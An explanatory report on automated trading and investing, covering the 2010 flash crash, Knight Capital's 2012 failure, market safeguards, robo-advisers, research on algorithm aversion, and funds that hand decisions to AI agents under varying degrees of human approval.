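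The algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts in the first 13 minutes. By then, offers to buy had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of that morning's level. Shortly before the low point, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier in the decline. Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate for the exchange operator CME, described a drop of 12.75 index points, more than 1%, in about half a second, after several traders had sold a total of only 1,100 contracts. At 2:45:28 CME's system automatically paused E-mini trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon after trading resumed.

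Many individual shares and funds kept falling. By 3 p.m., investors had made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices at least 60% away from those of 20 minutes earlier. Some shares sold for a penny because the only remaining bids were stub quotes, placeholder orders that dealers never expected anyone to accept. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

The rule was reasonable for an ordinary day, but it didn't include a person's decision about when conditions were no longer ordinary. The fund could have built that decision in by setting a lowest acceptable price or a maximum number of contracts per minute.

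The fund and the exchange both denied that this order caused the crash. In FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, Waddell & Reed said that its 75,000 contracts were about 1% of the day's volume and that prices had risen during part of its selling. CME Group (2010) said that the fund made less than 5% of all sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the decline, and more than half of its own sales while prices were recovering. This is consistent with the regulators' figures, which show that 40,000 of the 75,000 contracts were still unsold when the market turned.

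These numbers rule out the fund as the main seller at the very bottom, but its earlier sales may have used up most of the willing buyers, so that 1,100 contracts were then enough to break the market. One per cent of a day's volume was also a lot for intermediaries to absorb. High-frequency traders and other intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts, and the algorithm sold nearly six times that many during the fall. Waddell & Reed and CME both had reputations to protect, and the regulators' account isn't fully independent of the academic one, because it drew on an early version of the work by Kirilenko and colleagues.

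The role of high-frequency traders is also in dispute. In a 2014 version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that these traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants. The published version makes the narrower claim that these traders did not change their pattern of trading as prices fell. Prosecutors later accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them. The large order probably mattered a great deal, but only because so many buyers had already left the market.

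### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

A program at Knight Capital, a broker responsible for about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares, sent orders that nobody had asked for. The market was normal at the time, and there was no crowd of sellers. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives a detailed history of the mistake. Knight neither admitted nor denied this account.

The program was an order router that split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg had relied on a counter to stop it when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight's programmers moved the counter to another part of the software and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

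In July 2012 Knight installed new code to take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. The programmers reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg, planning to delete the old function at the same time. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when copying the new code. Knight did not require a second person to check the installation.

Between about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August and the market's opening at 9:30, Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed them as alerts and its staff generally didn't read them.

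After the opening, seven servers handled their orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg without the counter and kept sending small orders after each customer's order was complete. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. It ended up holding about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and was short about $3.15 billion in 74 others. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for over half of the trading, and their prices moved by more than 10%.

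Senior staff saw large positions building up in one account as soon as the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to any system that could block orders. The risk screen didn't display the limit, so whoever was watching had to remember it. The screen also fell behind when trading was heavy.

Knight's technicians looked for the fault while the router was still running. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers start using Power Peg too. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million, over $2 million for each of the 212 orders. No one decided to disconnect the router first and find the cause later. The SEC found that the technicians had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect it. Proposals for AI kill switches raise the same problem of deciding when to use them.

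Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used data from a weekend test to quote live prices. The firm fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

### Halts, price bands and pre-trade checks

Automated trading survived all four episodes. The authorities and exchanges instead put limits around it, most of which other machines enforce.

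After the 1987 crash, the Task Force recommended circuit breakers, meaning price limits and trading halts that would apply across shares, futures and options. US exchanges introduced market-wide halts in 1988, with thresholds set in advance so that traders would not have to guess from an official's remarks whether the market was about to close. The 2010 flash crash did not trigger the halts, because the Dow's largest fall that day was about 9% and the lowest threshold was 10%. Since 2013, a fall in the S&P 500 of 7% or 13% from the previous day's close has halted trading for 15 minutes, except late in the day. A 20% fall ends trading until the next day.

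A market-wide halt can't help when one company's shares drop to a penny while the index barely moves. US exchanges therefore introduced price bands for single stocks in 2013. For most large companies, the band is 5% on either side of the average price over the previous five minutes. If that average is $40, the exchanges' computers block any trade below $38 or above $42. If sellers still can't find enough buyers at $38 after 15 seconds, trading in the stock pauses for five minutes. The bands are wider for smaller companies and near the close.

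Price bands and trading halts respond to price movements, and by then a faulty program may already have bought a great deal. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to check orders before they reach the market. Their controls must block orders with mistaken prices or sizes, apparent duplicates, and orders that would take a customer or the broker itself over a preset financial limit. Brokers must also review these controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

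The rule was already in force when Knight's router failed. Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met it, but their review had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive had certified that Knight had "processes" to comply, but not that its controls actually complied. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. It also had to hire an outside consultant to review its software and controls, but it could continue using automated trading.

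Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic block at the account's $2 million limit would have stopped the orders in about one second. Even with a perfect screen, a person would hardly have had time to read the number. People had similarly little time to react in 2010, when the E-mini's last plunge took half a second. People still choose how far a price may fall or how much a broker may risk, but they have to choose before trading starts.

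These limits offer little protection against a repeat of August 2007. When similar market-neutral funds close their positions, some shares fall and others rise, so the index may hardly change. Each order can also be normal in size and price, and within the broker's limits. A pre-trade check at one broker cannot detect that a dozen funds elsewhere are making the same trade.

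## Robo-advisers and people's willingness to delegate, since 2008

In 2010, the US company Betterment, founded two years earlier, began using software to split ordinary savers' money between stocks and bonds. Its rival Wealthfront, also founded in 2008, followed in 2011. People soon called these services robo-advisers. Automation had until then mostly handled the execution of trades, but robo-advisers took over one of the first decisions in the investment process.

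Around 2016, robo-advisers charged as little as 0.2% of a client's money per year, and some accepted accounts of $500. US financial planners charged an average of 1.35% and typically wanted clients with at least $50,000.

### From questionnaire to portfolio

A new client answers questions about her age, her goals, when she will need the money, and how she would react to losses, such as a 20% fall in her investments in a month. The software turns her answers into a risk score. Each range of scores corresponds to a model portfolio, a ready-made list of funds and the percentage to hold in each. Suppose a service scores clients from 0 to 100 and has five model portfolios, holding between 20% and 90% in stocks. The saver with $100,000 scores 55 and gets the middle portfolio, with 60% in stocks and 40% in bonds, all in low-cost index funds. Once she accepts, the software buys the funds.

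From then on, the service uses a standing rule to keep her portfolio close to that split. It can often avoid selling anything by putting her new deposits into whichever fund has fallen below its target share.

Many US services also offer tax-loss harvesting, which means selling an investment at a loss to reduce the client's tax bill. Suppose a client paid $20,000 for a fund that is now worth $17,000. The software sells it and immediately buys a similar fund, so she stays invested. It doesn't buy the same fund back right away because US tax rules disallow the loss if an investor buys a "substantially identical" investment within 30 days. If she has taxable gains elsewhere and pays 15% on them, the $3,000 loss saves her $450 this year. But her new fund cost only $17,000, so if she later sells it for $25,000, she will owe tax on a gain of $8,000 instead of $5,000. At the same tax rate, that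 adds $450 to her tax bill, so the main benefit is having the use of that money until then.

### How much to hold in stocks

The simplest textbook formula for the split assumes that the client can choose only between a stock fund and a safe investment such as cash. Let w be the fraction of her money in stocks and μ their expected excess return, meaning the return above the safe rate. Let σ² be the variance of stock returns, which is their volatility squared, and let A be her risk aversion. The formula assumes that she values a portfolio at

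wμ − ½Aw²σ²

The first term is her expected reward. The second is a penalty for risk, which quadruples when she doubles her holding of stocks. The best w is the point at which a little more in stocks would add as much penalty as reward. There, μ = Awσ², so

w = μ / (Aσ²)

With an expected excess return of 5% and volatility of 16%, a client with risk aversion of 4 should hold 0.05 / (4 × 0.0256), or 49%, in stocks. If her risk aversion is 2, she should hold 98%. The table shows both allocations for $100,000, with the rest in cash.

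| Risk aversion | Share in stocks | Expected gain per year above the safe rate | Loss if stocks fall 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | $4,900 | $39,100 |
| 3 | 65% | $3,300 | $26,000 |
| 4 | 49% | $2,400 | $19,500 |
| 6 | 33% | $1,600 | $13,000 |

If one answer in the questionnaire changes her risk aversion from 4 to 2, the software moves about $49,000 into stocks. Its later actions involve much less money. Rebalancing moved $4,800 in the earlier example, and tax-loss harvesting postponed a $450 tax bill. The answer could also expose her to losses beyond the 35% limit in her mandate. She may not know how she would react to a large loss until she has had one, and she might answer differently after a good year for stocks than after a bad one.

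Real services reduce this sensitivity by asking several questions and offering only a few portfolios. They also choose among many investments, so they must consider how these move together. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising* (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2018) describes the standard method, mean-variance optimisation, which selects the portfolio with the highest expected return at each level of risk. Its results depend heavily on estimates that are hard to make precisely, so firms adjust them in various ways and usually keep the details secret.

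People still make most of the important decisions. The firm's investment committee chooses the funds and sets the model portfolios. If it lowered its forecast for stock returns from 5% to 4% above the safe rate, the formula would cut the share in stocks from 49% to 39% for every client with a risk aversion of 4. Staff decide which scores match which portfolios and how much drift triggers a trade. Clients decide whether to join and how to answer the questionnaire.

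### A portfolio tool in India

D'Acunto and colleagues studied a tool that left more of the decision to the investor. An Indian brokerage introduced it in July 2015 as a free service for clients who picked their own stocks. The tool loaded a client's holdings, added as many as 15 heavily traded stocks, and used three years of daily prices to calculate the mix with the highest Sharpe ratio (the average return above the risk-free rate divided by volatility). The client could then place all the trades with one click or ignore the proposal.

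Although the brokerage had promoted the tool heavily, about 11,300 of the roughly 265,500 accounts that traded during the study (4%) used it. The median user ran it only once. Users resembled other clients in age and sex, but they had more than twice as much money at the brokerage and already traded more often.

The researchers first compared each user's behaviour in the month before and the month after using the tool. Clients with only one or two stocks roughly doubled the number they held, and their portfolios became less volatile and performed better. Clients with more than ten stocks ended up with slightly fewer. Their returns did not change noticeably, but they traded more and so paid higher fees.

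All groups became less prone to some well-known mistakes, including the disposition effect, the tendency to sell investments that have gained value and keep those that have lost it. Before using the tool, clients were about two percentage points more likely to sell a winner than a loser on a given day. This gap then shrank by 0.6 points, or roughly 30%. Clients also became less likely to single out their best-performing stocks for sale, but their habit of buying stocks that had just risen barely changed. Some of the improvement may have come from the tool's own trades, which do not favour selling winners. The study could not measure how much clients had learned.

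People who choose to use such a tool may have been about to change their behaviour anyway. To address this, D'Acunto and colleagues used records of calls that the brokerage's human advisers made on certain days to promote the tool. They compared clients who answered and used it during the call with clients whom the same advisers tried to reach that day but who did not pick up. The disposition effect again shrank, and users' returns relative to the market improved by 3.1 percentage points in a month, but this time volatility did not detectably fall.

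The phone comparison is better than a simple before-and-after test, but it doesn't remove self-selection, because everyone in the first group had agreed to use the tool, while the second group must have included some people who would have refused. A month is also too short to judge investment performance, and there is no reason to expect an extra 3.1 points every month. The published version by D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2019) still concludes that investors who started with few stocks got less volatile portfolios and better returns. The evidence that these investors became better diversified is stronger than the evidence that their higher returns would last.

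### Vanguard's automated service

Clients of Vanguard's Personal Advisor Services hand over much more. The service builds a financial plan from a client's goals, time horizon and risk tolerance, and assigns her to one of five glide paths, which are schedules for changing her mix of investments as she ages. A human adviser explains the plan. Once she accepts it, the software trades without asking her again. It checks her portfolio every quarter and trades if the mix has moved far from its target.

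In *The diversification and welfare effects of robo-advising*, Rossi and Utkus (2024) followed 55,202 people who had managed their own Vanguard accounts, joined the service between 2015 and 2017, and stayed for at least six months. They were mostly near or past retirement, with an average age of 64, and the median investor had about $408,000 in their accounts. The table compares their average portfolios one month before joining and six months after.

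| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 56% | 59% |
| Bonds | 25% | 39% |
| Cash | 19% | 2% |
| Fund holdings in index funds | 46% | 81% |
| Fund holdings in international funds | 11% | 31% |
| Annual cost of the funds | 0.23% | 0.10% |

Clients' average share in stocks hardly changed, but the range narrowed. The middle 80% of clients had between 25% and 100% in stocks before joining, and between 40% and 85% afterwards. Clients also ended up in many of the same few funds.

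Rossi and Utkus estimated that volatility fell by 16%, while expected returns fell only slightly. The average Sharpe ratio rose from 0.33 to 0.38. The worst portfolios improved most, with the ratio rising from 0.08 to 0.31 at the 5th percentile and from 0.40 to 0.42 at the 95th. When the researchers used a machine-learning method to compare 14 client characteristics, the share held in stocks before joining was by far the best predictor of a client's gain, and people who had held few stocks tended to gain the most. As in India, clients who already had well-diversified portfolios had little to gain.

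The method behind these estimates partly favours the service. Rossi and Utkus calculated expected returns from how strongly each holding moved with a world stock index, so the estimates ignore any skill a client has at picking funds and rate a global mix of index funds highly. When they used a US index instead, the average improvement for a given investor fell from 10.9% to 7.4%.

The calculation also leaves out the advisory fee, which was 0.30% a year for most clients. Someone with $400,000 would save about $520 a year on fund costs but pay $1,200 for the advice, raising her total costs by $680. Deducting this from expected returns would lower the average Sharpe ratio after joining from 0.38 to about 0.36, removing roughly two-fifths of the gain. Clients also saved an average of six hours, which Rossi and Utkus value at about $450 a year. Whether the service was worth its price therefore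 depends on how bad the client's old portfolio was and how much she disliked managing it.

The researchers call their results descriptive because clients chose to join the service. Utkus worked for Vanguard until 2020, and Rossi was an unpaid consultant there to get access to the data. Still, the portfolio changes are hard to attribute to anything but the service, since its software made the trades.

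Rossi and Utkus think this automatic trading is crucial. They cite an earlier experiment in which very few German households followed the unbiased financial advice they received. At Vanguard, clients had to agree only once. The Indian investors kept control of every trade, and those who were already diversified used it to trade more without earning better returns. The comparison is only suggestive because the two groups differed in wealth, country and type of investment, but keeping control can hurt investors who use it badly.

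### Why people refuse a better forecast

People often prefer their own judgement to an algorithm's even when the algorithm is more accurate. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested whether seeing the algorithm make mistakes is part of the reason. In their first experiment, 361 participants played the role of an admissions officer and predicted how well real business students had done compared with their classmates. Some first made 15 practice predictions and saw the results, some saw a statistical model's predictions and results, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on their own predictions or the model's for ten more students.

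The model would have earned participants an average of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for their own predictions, yet people who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it. Across all five experiments, 83% of those who saw both sets of results saw the model beat the human, but this group was still among the least likely to bet on the model. Seeing the model's errors reduced people's confidence in it, while seeing a person's larger errors had no consistent effect on confidence in the person. The pattern also held when participants chose between the model and a stranger, so pride in their own judgement can't be the whole explanation.

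The researchers then looked for a way to make people more willing to use an imperfect model. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 participants to predict students' scores on a mathematics test and told them that the model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. According to an earlier draft of the paper, 32% of those who couldn't change the model's predictions chose to use it, compared with 76% of those who could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles.

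In an online experiment with 816 people, participants were more willing to use a model when they could adjust its predictions, but the amount of adjustment allowed hardly mattered. When they could not change the predictions, 47% chose the model, compared with 71% when they could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles and 68% when the limit was 2. On average, participants adjusted the predictions by less than they were allowed. They made more accurate predictions when they could adjust the model, mainly because more of them used it.

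A firm that wants clients to stick with a sensible portfolio could let them exclude one fund or change the share in stocks by two percentage points. That might make them much more comfortable while barely changing the portfolio. But a client's sense of control is a poor guide to how much she has. A firm could keep a small slider on the screen while its software took over nearly every important decision. Clients can also have more control than they realize, as when a client treats the risk questionnaire as a formality although one of her answers moves half her savings.

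### When people prefer the algorithm

In six other experiments, reported in *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that ordinary people followed the same advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm instead of a person. The tasks included estimating a quantity from an image and predicting the popularity of songs. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who regularly make forecasts relied on the algorithm less than ordinary people did, which made them less accurate.

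The two sets of results conflict less than their titles suggest. Most of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants chose the model when they had not yet seen it perform. Many people seem to trust an algorithm at first, especially if the alternative is someone else's opinion, and lose that trust after seeing it fail. *In Praise of Computation* (2025) reports preliminary findings that people in a range of settings were about equally divided between a human decision-maker and an algorithm. Many moved towards the algorithm after learning something about it, but many did not.

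For investing, the loss of trust is probably more important than the initial attitude. Every portfolio with stocks will have bad years. A client who reacts as the participants did may leave a sound service after its first large loss and go back to managing her money worse. The Vanguard study offers little evidence on this, because stocks mostly rose while its clients were joining. The laboratory evidence is also limited, since participants risked a few dollars of bonus pay on students' results, not their own savings. The models they saw only produced numbers, whereas the AI agents that some brokerages now let into customer accounts can explain a loss in conversation. Such explanations might preserve a client's trust whether or not it is warranted.

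### Assets and closures

In February 2019, Vanguard's robo-adviser managed $115 billion, more than all others combined, according to Rossi and Utkus. Its clients could talk to a human adviser, and the researchers found signs that this contact made people more likely to join and less likely to leave. However, Vanguard could also offer the service to its many existing customers, so its lead is weak evidence that savers insist on having a person involved.

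The independent firms were much smaller. At the end of 2017, Betterment managed about $12 billion for 306,000 customers, an average of $39,000 each. A 0.25% fee on that average brings in about $98 per customer per year. That has to cover advertising, support and software, so the business needs a very large number of customers.

Some companies reached that scale. Wealthfront passed $50 billion in client assets in 2023 and listed its shares in 2025. Several large banks gave up, however. Goldman Sachs sold Marcus Invest, its service for small investors, to Betterment in 2024, and UBS later announced that it would close its own robo-adviser. Goldman's product failed, but the sale moved its clients to another automated service, so it is little evidence that savers wanted to make their own investment decisions again.

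## Investment funds, from statistical models to AI agents

Robo-advisers assign portfolios that a firm's staff have designed, and they rarely choose individual shares. Some professional funds began letting models choose shares in the 1980s. The mathematician Jim Simons founded Renaissance Technologies in 1982, and the computer scientist David Shaw founded D. E. Shaw in 1988. Both firms ran systematic funds, in which trades follow from a model. The industry calls the older approach, in which a manager judges case by case, discretionary.

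People in a systematic fund still make important decisions. They build and test the algorithms and set the fund's objectives and strategy, notes CAASA (2024), a Canadian association for alternative investments. But they don't need an opinion about any individual company.

### How a signal becomes a position

A signal is a number that helps predict an investment's return. One old example is the earnings yield, a company's yearly profit divided by its market value. Suppose the companies on a fund's list have an average yield of 5%, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of two percentage points. Company A yields 8%, which is 1.5 standard deviations above average, so its score z is 1.5. Company B yields 3% and scores −1.

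The fund then converts each score into a forecast. A common formula is

α = IC × σ × z

Here α is the return the fund expects from a share above the market's return, and σ is the volatility of that extra return. IC, the information coefficient, is the correlation between past scores and the returns that followed. It would be 1 for a perfect signal and 0 for a useless one, but even good signals are much nearer to 0. This example uses 0.05.

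The fund can size the position with the formula used earlier to divide a saver's money between stocks and cash, w = α/(Aσ²), where A is risk aversion. The table assumes a market-neutral fund with $100 million and a risk aversion of 10.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 1.5 | −1 |
| Volatility | 30% | 20% |
| Forecast extra return | 2.25% | −1% |
| Position | Buy $2.5 million | Sell short $2.5 million |

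The forecast for B is weaker, but B is also less volatile, so the positions come out the same size.

Trading costs can exceed the benefit of moving to the formula's ideal position. If the fund already owns $2.1 million of company A, buying another $400,000 would cost $800 at 20 basis points. By the same reasoning that sized the position, holding the ideal amount would add only about $720 a year, so the program doesn't buy more. Other rules cap the size of each position or the total in one industry. The remaining trades go to an execution algorithm.

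With an IC of 0.05, the fund would be right about the direction of a share's extra return only about 52% of the time. It makes money by taking many such bets at once. Richard Grinold's 1989 rule of thumb puts the ratio of expected extra return to risk at about IC × √N, where N is the number of independent bets. With 25 bets the ratio is 0.25, and with 400 it is 1. A stock-picker who can follow only 20 companies would need far better forecasts to compete.

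With 400 positions of this kind, the fund would hold shares and short positions worth roughly six times its capital, so it matters a great deal that the positions are independent. If other funds use similar signals, the positions can all lose money together, as similar ones did in August 2007.

People approve this whole procedure in advance and then let it run. It is a standing rule, like the saver's instruction to rebalance at 63%, but nobody could predict its trades without a computer.

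### The first machine-learning funds

In the example, a person chose the earnings yield and could explain why cheap companies might do well. With machine learning, a program instead searches past data for the combination of facts that best predicted returns. The people who run the program may not know why that combination worked.

Rebellion Research, a New York firm that four young founders set up in 2003, was among the first to try this with clients' money. Its program, nicknamed Star, used Bayesian networks, which represent how the probability of one event depends on others. Each morning Star produced a list of recommendations, and a human trader carried them out. This reversed the division of work on the big trading desks, where people chose the shares and programs bought them. The trader could presumably refuse a recommendation, much as in trade-by-trade approval, but in practice the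 trader's job was to execute the trades.

In October 2017 the company EquBot launched AIEQ, an exchange-traded fund that anyone with a brokerage account could buy. It used IBM's Watson technology to read a great many documents and choose US stocks. From then until the end of 2024, its investors earned far less than they would have in an S&P 500 index fund, and AIEQ's fee of 0.75% a year explains only a small part of the gap. One fund's results can't settle whether machines can pick stocks, but they show that reading many documents does not by itself produce good choices.

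### Models against managers and analysts

Larger comparisons give a more even result. *Man vs. Machine* (Harvey, Rattray and colleagues, 2017) compared systematic and discretionary hedge funds. The sample covered 9,137 funds from 1996 to 2014, according to LeCompte's summary, *The Value of Fund Manager Discretion?* Among macro funds, which bet on the direction of whole economies, systematic ones earned an alpha of 4.9% a year after fees and discretionary ones 1.6%. Among funds that picked shares, systematic ones earned 1.1% and discretionary ones 1.2%. Rattray was chief investment officer of Man Group, which sells systematic funds, and Harvey advised the firm, so the macro result calls for more caution than the near-tie in shares.

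The economist Simona Abis used software to classify US share funds as quantitative or discretionary from their prospectuses, then compared the two groups. In her theory, quantitative funds can process more information but find it harder to change strategy. Her data fitted this theory. Quantitative funds held more stocks, focused on stock picking, and crowded into the same trades more often. Discretionary managers switched between picking stocks and timing the market, did relatively better in downturns, and favoured companies with less information available about them. This evidence suggests that models are most useful when data is plentiful and conditions resemble the past.

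In *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion about the research that comes before a trade. They trained an "AI analyst" on company disclosures, industry trends and economic indicators, then compared its forecasts with those of professional stock analysts. The AI predicted stock returns better than most analysts, and it did best when there was a large amount of public information. People did better when a forecast required institutional knowledge, for example when a company was in financial distress or much of its value lay in intangible assets such as patents and brands.

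The researchers then gave the model the analysts' forecasts as an additional input. This combined version was more accurate than 57.8% of the analysts' forecasts and beat the AI alone in most years, according to IR Impact's *From man versus machine to man plus machine* (2023). It also made substantially fewer extreme errors. Its advantage over the analysts is modest, since a model no better than they are would be more accurate about half the time.

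Analysts caught up with the machine once "alternative data" (such as card spending or satellite images) covered the companies they followed, but only if their employers had also invested in AI. The combined model uses human forecasts as an input, so a firm that replaced its analysts with the model would lose part of the model's advantage over them.

### Bridgewater's AIA fund

Bridgewater Associates, a US hedge fund firm that manages about $102 billion, has handed money to a model more gradually and publicly than most firms. For decades, its computers applied rules that its staff derived from their own understanding of cause and effect. Bridgewater's *AIA Labs* (AIA originally stood for Artificial Investment Associate) describes a more ambitious aim, "a fully artificial investor that can outcompete humans".

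Greg Jensen, Bridgewater's co-chief investment officer, had been thinking about machine learning since 2012, and the firm hired the statistician Jasjeet Sekhon to lead the science in 2018. In late 2023 Bridgewater gave the system about $100 million to manage inside its main fund, Pure Alpha. A separate fund followed on 1 July 2024, with almost $2 billion from more than half a dozen clients (Basak 2024, *Bridgewater starts $2 billion fund that uses machine learning for decision-making*). The firm had therefore prepared for over a decade and tested the system live for about half a year before it increased the sum roughly twentyfold.

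Growth has since slowed. Around the end of 2025, Reuters reporter Sen put the fund at $5 billion. By autumn 2026 it held just over $4.5 billion, according to Reuters' *Bridgewater's flagship macro fund posts double-digit gains this year, sources say*. That is between 4% and 5% of the money Bridgewater manages.

The 2025 returns below come from Institutional Investor's *Behind Bridgewater's Surge*, those for the first half of 2026 from CNA's *Bridgewater's flagship macro fund gains 8.1% in first half amid market volatility*, and those for the first nine months from Reuters. All three relied on unnamed sources.

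| Period | AIA fund | Pure Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 11% | 34% |
| First half of 2026 | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| First nine months of 2026 | 16.4% | 18.4% |

At these rates, $100 invested in the AIA fund at the start of 2025 would have become about $129 by late September 2026, compared with $159 in Pure Alpha. Pure Alpha took more risk. The versions in the 2025 figures are called Pure Alpha 18 Percent and AIA Labs 15, names that appear to refer to their volatility targets. At a 15% target, Pure Alpha would still have returned about 28% in 2025. But that was an exceptional year for the people at Bridgewater, and the AIA fund's 11% would have looked respectable beside Pure Alpha's returns in most of the previous decade.

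Reuters also reports that the AIA strategy has returned an average of 13.2% a year since late 2023. Three months earlier the figure was 11.3%. If one good quarter can raise the average by almost two points, the record is still too short to infer much about skill from it.

Bridgewater makes a different case for the fund. Its chief executive, Nir Bar Dea, said in 2025 that the fund's alpha was "uncorrelated to what our humans do", AI Street reported. If so, clients could benefit from owning both funds even though one earns less, because the funds' bad months would tend not to coincide. The returns above cover too few periods to test this.

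Investors have asked Jensen how he would stop the machine from getting out of control. He told Basak that people would help with risk management, obtaining data and executing trades. In September 2026 he described two ways of using AI at the firm, according to finanzen.ch's *Schafft KI bessere Investment-Entscheidungen bei Aktien?* (2026). In one, models assist human portfolio managers. In the other, AI leads the investment decision and people keep control. Since people handle both the risk limits and the execution, they should be able to stop the fund at either point. It is less clear whether anyone reviews a trade before it happens, or what would justify overruling one. Knight Capital's staff could also disconnect their router, but they had no rule for when to do it.

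Jensen thinks AI is a few years away from being much better than everyone at Bridgewater put together, but the firm warns on its AIA Labs page that the output of AI tools "will inevitably contain a degree of inaccuracy and error". In June 2026 its researchers reported that general-purpose language models struggled even with the simplest parts of an investor's job, such as filtering information. The researchers also said they had trained a specialised model to do it better.

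### AlphaGPT's division of work

Man Group has automated the researcher's job instead of the portfolio manager's. AlphaGPT, a system at its quantitative unit Man Numeric, looks for new signals like the earnings yield in the example above. According to AI Street, one agent proposes ideas, another writes the code to test them, and a third checks whether the results are statistically significant, make economic sense and carry acceptable risk.

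The first agent reads academic papers and descriptions of datasets, then writes down a hypothesis with an economic reason for it. The second agent writes code, fetches market data and runs a backtest only after the hypothesis is written down. After that point, neither a person nor an agent may change the hypothesis. Ziang Fang, a portfolio manager at Man Numeric, explains in AI Street's *Inside Man Group’s AlphaGPT* that this rule prohibits reversing a signal after seeing the results.

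The rule is needed to limit false discoveries. If the system tests 1,000 worthless ideas and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, about 50 will look like discoveries. If a researcher may also reverse a failed signal and claim to have expected the opposite, another 50 or so will pass. Human researchers face the same problem, but an agent that does in minutes what takes a person days can produce false discoveries much faster. Requiring a written reason helps only to a point, since language models are very good at producing plausible ones.

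People review the signal at the end of the process. Developers inspect the code line by line, and an investment committee holds the signal to the same standard as a colleague's work. Once the committee approves it, the signal is used to trade real money, and monitoring tools compare its results with the backtest.

It is uncertain how much the system has produced. Early in its use, Hedgeweek's *Man Group deploys agentic AI for quant signal discovery* reported that the firm had approved several dozen AlphaGPT signals for live trading. In a July 2026 interview that appears in The Transcript Desk's *One of the World’s Largest Hedge Funds on Its 86x Growth*, Man Group's technology chief, Gary Collier, said that 15 or 20 models had gone all the way through. One model may combine several signals, which would reconcile the figures, or the two counts may cover different things. The committee's approval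 of an idea doesn't show that the idea made money.

AlphaGPT is a good example of having people approve models instead of the thousands of orders those models generate. A committee that considers 15 or 20 models in a year and a half has time to argue about each one. Collier says the firm never wants its only explanation for a trade to be "The AI did it". It can set that standard partly because it holds most positions for days, weeks or months. He adds that the neural networks of high-frequency traders can be impossible to interpret.

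### Who approves trades in the newer funds

Several smaller firms say they have gone further than Man Group. They differ most visibly in what happens between an agent's idea and the order.

Poesis, a Californian firm, keeps a person at that point. Its founders are Alex Popa, formerly of the fund company Capital Group, and Charles Elkan, who once led machine learning at Goldman Sachs. Its first strategy, AI Clarity, owns 80 to 100 large US companies and aims to hold each for about three years. *Goldman Sachs and Capital Group Veterans Will Open Poesis's AI-Run Equity Strategy* (2026) reports that agents do the research, propose trades and help with timing, while Popa's team sets the risk limits and approves every trade. Replacing a third of 100 holdings each year takes about 67 purchases and sales, or a little more than one a week. At that pace a person can consider each trade before approving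 it, which would be hard with the 288 approvals a day that an always-on cryptocurrency agent might request.

Poesis' job advertisement *Engineering Lead, Agents* instead emphasises "autonomous agents that predict markets, construct portfolios, and manage risk". Poesis has also let teams of agents run two strategies for a week entirely by themselves, without approvals, according to The Insider's *Бывшие управляющие Capital Group и Goldman Sachs запускают хедж-фонд*. One strategy was patient, in the style of Warren Buffett, and the other was fast and market-neutral. Both stayed within their mandates. This is a small but useful result for the fast strategy. It is weaker evidence for the patient one, because an agent with a three-year horizon could stay within its mandate for a week by doing almost nothing.

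Instacart co-founder Apoorva Mehta's firm, Abundance, gives AI more freedom. Hedgeweek's *Instacart co-founder launches AI-driven hedge fund* reports Mehta's claim that some of the firm's strategies are already fully AI-driven, while people still oversee the development of others. He expects automation to spread to capital allocation. AI would then divide the firm's money among strategies as well as choose investments within them.

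In April, Lumenai (2026), a firm in Connecticut, announced a fund in which AI agents would continuously find investments, evaluate them and manage their risk. People would focus on governance, risk supervision and strategy. Lumenai planned to start the fund around 1 June, but the announcement does not confirm that it launched. The firm believed it would be the first institutional hedge fund with an agentic design. Phasic (2026), a firm in Colorado, had already said in February that its "agentic AI-managed" fund had been running since August 2025. Phasic's AI independently adjusts holdings in S&P 500 companies, within limits that other software enforces.

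| Fund | Who approves a trade | What people keep | What the firm has shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poesis | People, every time | Risk limits and the final decision | Trading with the founders' money since August 2026 |
| Abundance | Apparently nobody, in some strategies | Oversight of strategies in development | Returns above benchmarks that Mehta did not name |
| Lumenai | The agents, by design | Governance, risk supervision, strategy | A plan with no trading history |
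| Phasic | The AI, within preset limits | The limits, and monitoring | A fund in operation, with no returns in its announcement |

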